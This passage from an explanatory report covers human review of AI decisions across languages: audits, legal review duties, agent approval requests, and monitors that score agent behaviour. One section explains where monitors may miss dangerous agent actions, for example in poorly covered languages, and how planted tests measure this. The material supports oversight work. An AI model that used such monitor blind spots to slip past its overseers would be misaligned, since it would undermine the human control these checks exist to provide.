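For the smallest languages, an audit can mean checking every request the system handles alone for several weeks. If a system receives 10,000 requests a week and 0.5% are in one language, that is 50 requests. If the system handles half of them without escalating, reviewers who check every one will need six weeks to reach a sample of 150, and the model may have changed by then.

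An audit does little for the people whose cases went wrong. If a system handles 10,000 cases in one language with a 5% error rate, checking 150 will correct seven or eight of the 500 errors. The benefit comes from what the operator does next, such as raising the threshold or withdrawing the system from that language.

The extra work can be small. In the earlier invented example, reviewers received 500 of the 1,000 requests in language B. If that is one week's volume, adding 30 audited cases a week raises the reviewers' load by 6% and gives a sample of 150 in five weeks. If the true selective error is 10%, the auditor would expect to find about 15 errors in that sample.

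### Sending cases to a person for other reasons

| Design | What it catches | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits in each language | Patterns of confident error | About 150 checks per language for a 2% limit | Most individual errors stand |
| Mandatory review of certain decisions | Confident errors in those decisions | A review of every such decision, right or wrong | Reviewers approve without looking, or the category is too narrow |
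| Review at the user's request | Errors that users notice | Few reviews if few people ask | Users don't notice, or can't ask in their language |
| A trigger for unrecognised language or dialect | Messages outside the tested languages | More waiting for the same speakers | The software mistakes the language with high confidence |
| No independent action until a threshold is validated | All errors that reviewers can recognise in that language | Review of every case | Speakers wait indefinitely because nobody validates a threshold |

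Mandatory review works best when it depends on what the software is about to do. A bank can require a person to approve every account closure, and the software can follow that rule without interpreting the customer's message. A rule that sends "all emergencies" to a nurse is weaker, because the model must first classify the message as an emergency. In the Indian health messages, strong models labelled about 15% of Roman-script emergencies as non-emergencies, so such a rule would not send those messages to a nurse.

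Review at the user's request draws on the user's knowledge of what they meant, which neither the model nor a distant reviewer has. Someone who asked to postpone a delivery will notice a reply confirming a cancellation. But users can't object to a decision they haven't been told about, or to wrong medical advice that sounds sensible. The request also has to reach a person directly. When an Instagram user appealed the removal of the Al-Shifa video, a classifier rejected the appeal.

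A language trigger escalates any message that the software can't confidently match to a list of languages in which the operator has tested the threshold. This would protect a Javanese speaker using a service tested only in Indonesian, if the software can tell the two languages apart. It would do little for speakers of African American English, because software will usually classify their messages as English.

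The most cautious design gives the system no independence in a language until the operator has a validated threshold for that language. Until then, the system can draft answers or take steps that are easy to reverse, such as putting a support ticket in a provisional queue. This design clearly suits Oromo and Tigrinya tweets, on which an untrained classifier did little better than guessing.

Full review also yields a label for every case, including those the model classified with high confidence. The operator can use the first few hundred reviewed cases to fit the threshold, then start automating if the results are good enough. But operators may neglect to do this for a small language, leaving its speakers in the slow queue for years.

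### Should the reviewer see the model's answer?

An operator must also decide what a reviewer sees when the model is unsure. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs for cases where a person makes the final decision. Under "selective abstention", the software withholds an uncertain prediction. Under "selective friction", it shows the prediction with a yellow flag marking it as uncertain.

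They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for two possible outcomes is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. A confidence threshold of 0.9 corresponds to an entropy of about 0.47.

Sargeant and colleagues' argument against withholding uncertain predictions is mainly legal. Withholding puts some cases on a manual track, where people wait longer and depend more on which official they get. Groups with little training data land there more often. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding is harder to justify because less harmful alternatives exist, including flags, recalibration and separate thresholds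 for each group. A flag keeps everyone on the same track and preserves the prediction, which may be useful even when it is uncertain.

The article applies this to credit and reoffending, using hypothetical cases and no language data. The argument probably carries over to language, though nobody seems to have tested it in court. Language is not a protected characteristic under the act, but race is, and a threshold that delays Tamil speakers will mostly delay people of one ethnic origin. An operator that could have fitted a separate threshold for Tamil but didn't would find the delay harder to defend. The operator could reply that, as Du and colleagues found, a separate threshold can't restore all the lost automation.

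The article acknowledges a lack of evidence that flags improve decisions. The worry is that a flag will lead an official to refuse an applicant whom the model tentatively favours. According to research the article cites, most human overrides of an algorithm are no better than random or favour groups that are already better off. Similarly, among the physicians who judged Chinese translations, those who saw only a quality label withheld fewer than half of the dangerous ones.

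In language cases, whether reviewers should see the model's answer before judging a message probably depends on how well they know the language. A fluent Tamil speaker loses little by judging the message before seeing the model's answer, and avoids being swayed by it. A reviewer with weak Tamil may need the answer first, but also needs the original text and some sign of which words are doubtful.

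Both designs rely on the model's own uncertainty, so they don't flag a wrong prediction with low entropy before it reaches the official. Sargeant and colleagues note that officials may approve such predictions without really checking them. They recommend recording whether the reviewer agreed with the prediction and why, which they consider the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping. To audit by language, the operator would also need to record the language of each case.

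### Which laws require review whatever the confidence?

| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Must a person review the case even if the model is confident? |
|---|---|---|
| US health rule on machine translation | In force | Yes, for critical or technical text |
| EU AI Act, identifying people remotely by biometrics | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Yes, two people, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act, other high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
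| EU Digital Services Act, reports by language | In force | No |
| UK data protection law, significant automated decisions | In force | Only if the person affected asks |

The clearest example of mandatory review is the US rule for hospitals and other health programmes that receive federal money. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The rule has no exception for a high quality score, so a hospital that used Google Translate for discharge instructions would need a translator to check even the sentences that the quality software had labelled as safe.

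The rule also requires employees who check translations to be proficient in the language, and claiming to speak it isn't enough, according to Holland & Knight's *OCR Shores Up Access to Healthcare with Nondiscrimination Protections* (2024). The rule is weaker on timing. Exceptions may apply in urgent situations, and McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* describes the review as due "as soon as practicable". A patient could therefore go home with an unchecked translation.

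For spoken interpretation, the rule also allows staff to act at once and check afterwards. In an emergency, they may rely on a relative or even a child until a qualified interpreter arrives, but the interpreter must then confirm or add to what was said. Raul, the boy who interpreted for himself in Boston, could still have done so at first, and the interpreter's later check might have caught the invented paralysis.

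The paragraph on machine translation may not apply when a chatbot processes a Swahili message directly and classifies the patient as safe to stay at home, because there may be no translation for anyone to review. The programme would still have to take reasonable steps to give the patient meaningful access, but that duty is much vaguer. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* likewise finds that the legal framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI.

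Recent changes to US civil rights rules have left this duty in place. A federal court struck down the gender-identity provisions of the 2024 rule that contains it, but the other provisions remain in force (Federal Register, 2026). The US health department, HHS, said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on national origin. In July it removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects from its regulations under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, people with such claims now effectively have no recourse under Title VI, but the change doesn't affect other laws. A patient whose Spanish messages wait longer because of a neutral threshold has therefore lost one possible ground for complaint.

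*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, watch for over-reliance on its output, override it and stop it. It requires people to check each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

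These duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses that includes hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

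Article 14 arguably calls for language audits, although it doesn't mention them. Overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and they can't detect errors the system makes with high confidence in Somali if they see only the Somali cases it flagged as uncertain. A regulator might accept this argument, but an operator could also claim to comply by providing a dashboard and an override button. The 2026 regulation removes one obstacle to auditing by widening the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. It now covers organisations that use AI systems as well as those that build them. Such use is allowed only exceptionally and where strictly necessary, but it could help an operator find out how its system treats speakers of a dialect.

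On this issue, the Digital Services Act mainly requires disclosure. The largest platforms have to report on their moderation twice a year, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports in a common format. *User Languages and the Digital Services Act*, a guide from the moderation company Checkstep, advises platforms to record the language of each post because a user's location doesn't reliably indicate it. But *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of moderation under the act, points out that platforms have no duty to report the language of the content they moderated. Outsiders who examine individual decisions therefore can't calculate error rates for Polish or Maltese themselves. The act restricts automation in one place, by barring platforms from settling users' complaints by automated means alone, but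 this protects only people who complain.

UK law has a similar weakness. Sargeant and colleagues explain that since a 2025 reform, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if people can contest them and ask for human intervention. These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, because the decision then doesn't count as solely automated. A company could therefore have an incentive to add a reviewer who approves everything. A Tamil speaker whose case went to a reviewer who doesn't know Tamil might have fewer rights than one whose case no person had seen.

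Public bodies in the UK face a stricter duty to investigate. The Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken the law by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The ruling did not require proof that the software was biased. If extended to language, this duty would come closer to requiring an audit than any of the US or EU rules discussed here.

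### Agents that ask for approval

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, such as reading an email, looking up an order and issuing a refund. Many ask a person for approval before certain steps. The studies that found gaps between languages tested classification and question answering, so applying their results to agents is an inference.

Confidence may be a poor trigger for escalation by agents, even apart from differences between languages. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?* examined 2,004 decisions by two model families, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Confidence was useful on structured questions but offered little value on software engineering tasks. The study didn't compare languages, both models are now old, and the paper treats the difference between tasks as more reliable than the exact figures. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a threshold tested on questions will work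 for an agent, in English or any other language.

Small differences in accuracy between languages can also grow over a long task. Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of getting each step of a ten-step task right in English and a 93% chance in Swahili. If the errors are independent and the agent never corrects itself, it completes 74% of English tasks without an error (0.97¹⁰) and 48% of Swahili ones (0.93¹⁰). Real agents catch some of their own errors, which would narrow the gap, but only if they can recognise the misunderstanding.

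Approval requests have the same weakness as translated review. If an agent misreads a Javanese customer who wants to postpone an order, it may ask its supervisor, "The customer wants to cancel. Approve?" The supervisor sees a reasonable request in clear English and approves it. Showing the customer's own words would help a supervisor who reads Javanese. If no supervisor does, the agent could restate the request to the customer in Javanese before acting, though it might misunderstand the reply too.

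It is safer to require approval based on the action. An operator can let an agent look up an order in any language but require a supervisor, or at least the customer, to confirm a cancellation or payment. Supervisors who get hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without reading them, so the list of actions that need approval has to be short.

### Monitors that flag behaviour

Some operators use a second model to monitor an agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions or written reasoning, scores how suspicious they are, and alerts a person if the score is high enough. It misses an escalation when it gives dangerous behaviour a low score.

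The closest evidence on language comes from content moderation, where software also scores text for harm. The systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested performed close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. A monitor might do just as badly on an agent working in those languages, or it might do better, since an agent's commands and code look much the same whatever language the user speaks. The risk seems greatest when the harm would come from what the agent writes to the user.

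Random audits are a poor check on a monitor because dangerous behaviour is rare. If an agent does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks, a random sample of 150 tasks has a 1.5% chance of including at least one case. An auditor would need about 30,000 clean tasks to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Planted tests take far less work. The operator mixes known examples of dangerous behaviour into the monitor's input in each language and counts how many it flags. If the monitor flags all 59 out of 59 examples in a language, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such examples. But the examples must be realistic, and those translated from English by a language model would probably be too easy to detect.

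### Why confidence should still choose most of the cases

These checks don't replace confidence-based escalation, which can find errors far more efficiently than random selection. On the voice-assistant commands, gpt-6-luna got about 34% of its Swahili answers wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, it escalated 64% of the commands, and 2.1% of all commands ended in errors that no reviewer saw. Escalating 64% at random would have left about 12% (0.36 × 34%). In English, the threshold left 3.0%, compared with about 13% for random selection. By this measure, confidence was at least as useful in Swahili as in English, although Swahili speakers had to wait for a reviewer more often.

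The advantage isn't guaranteed. In African languages, the stated confidence of Grimbly's open models ranked answers barely better than chance. When confidence is this unreliable, an operator should use another measure of confidence or stop automating.

Reviewing everything is rarely affordable. At 700 cases a day, the lower of the quotas that content moderators described, a service with 100,000 requests a day would need 143 reviewers on duty to review every one. If it escalated 41% of them, as gpt-6-luna did in English, it would need 59. Checking another 150 cases a week in each of 50 languages, drawn from those the model handled without escalating, would take about two more full-time reviewers at that pace, or about nine if they spent four times as long on each case. Hiring them would be harder, because together they would need to read all 50 languages.
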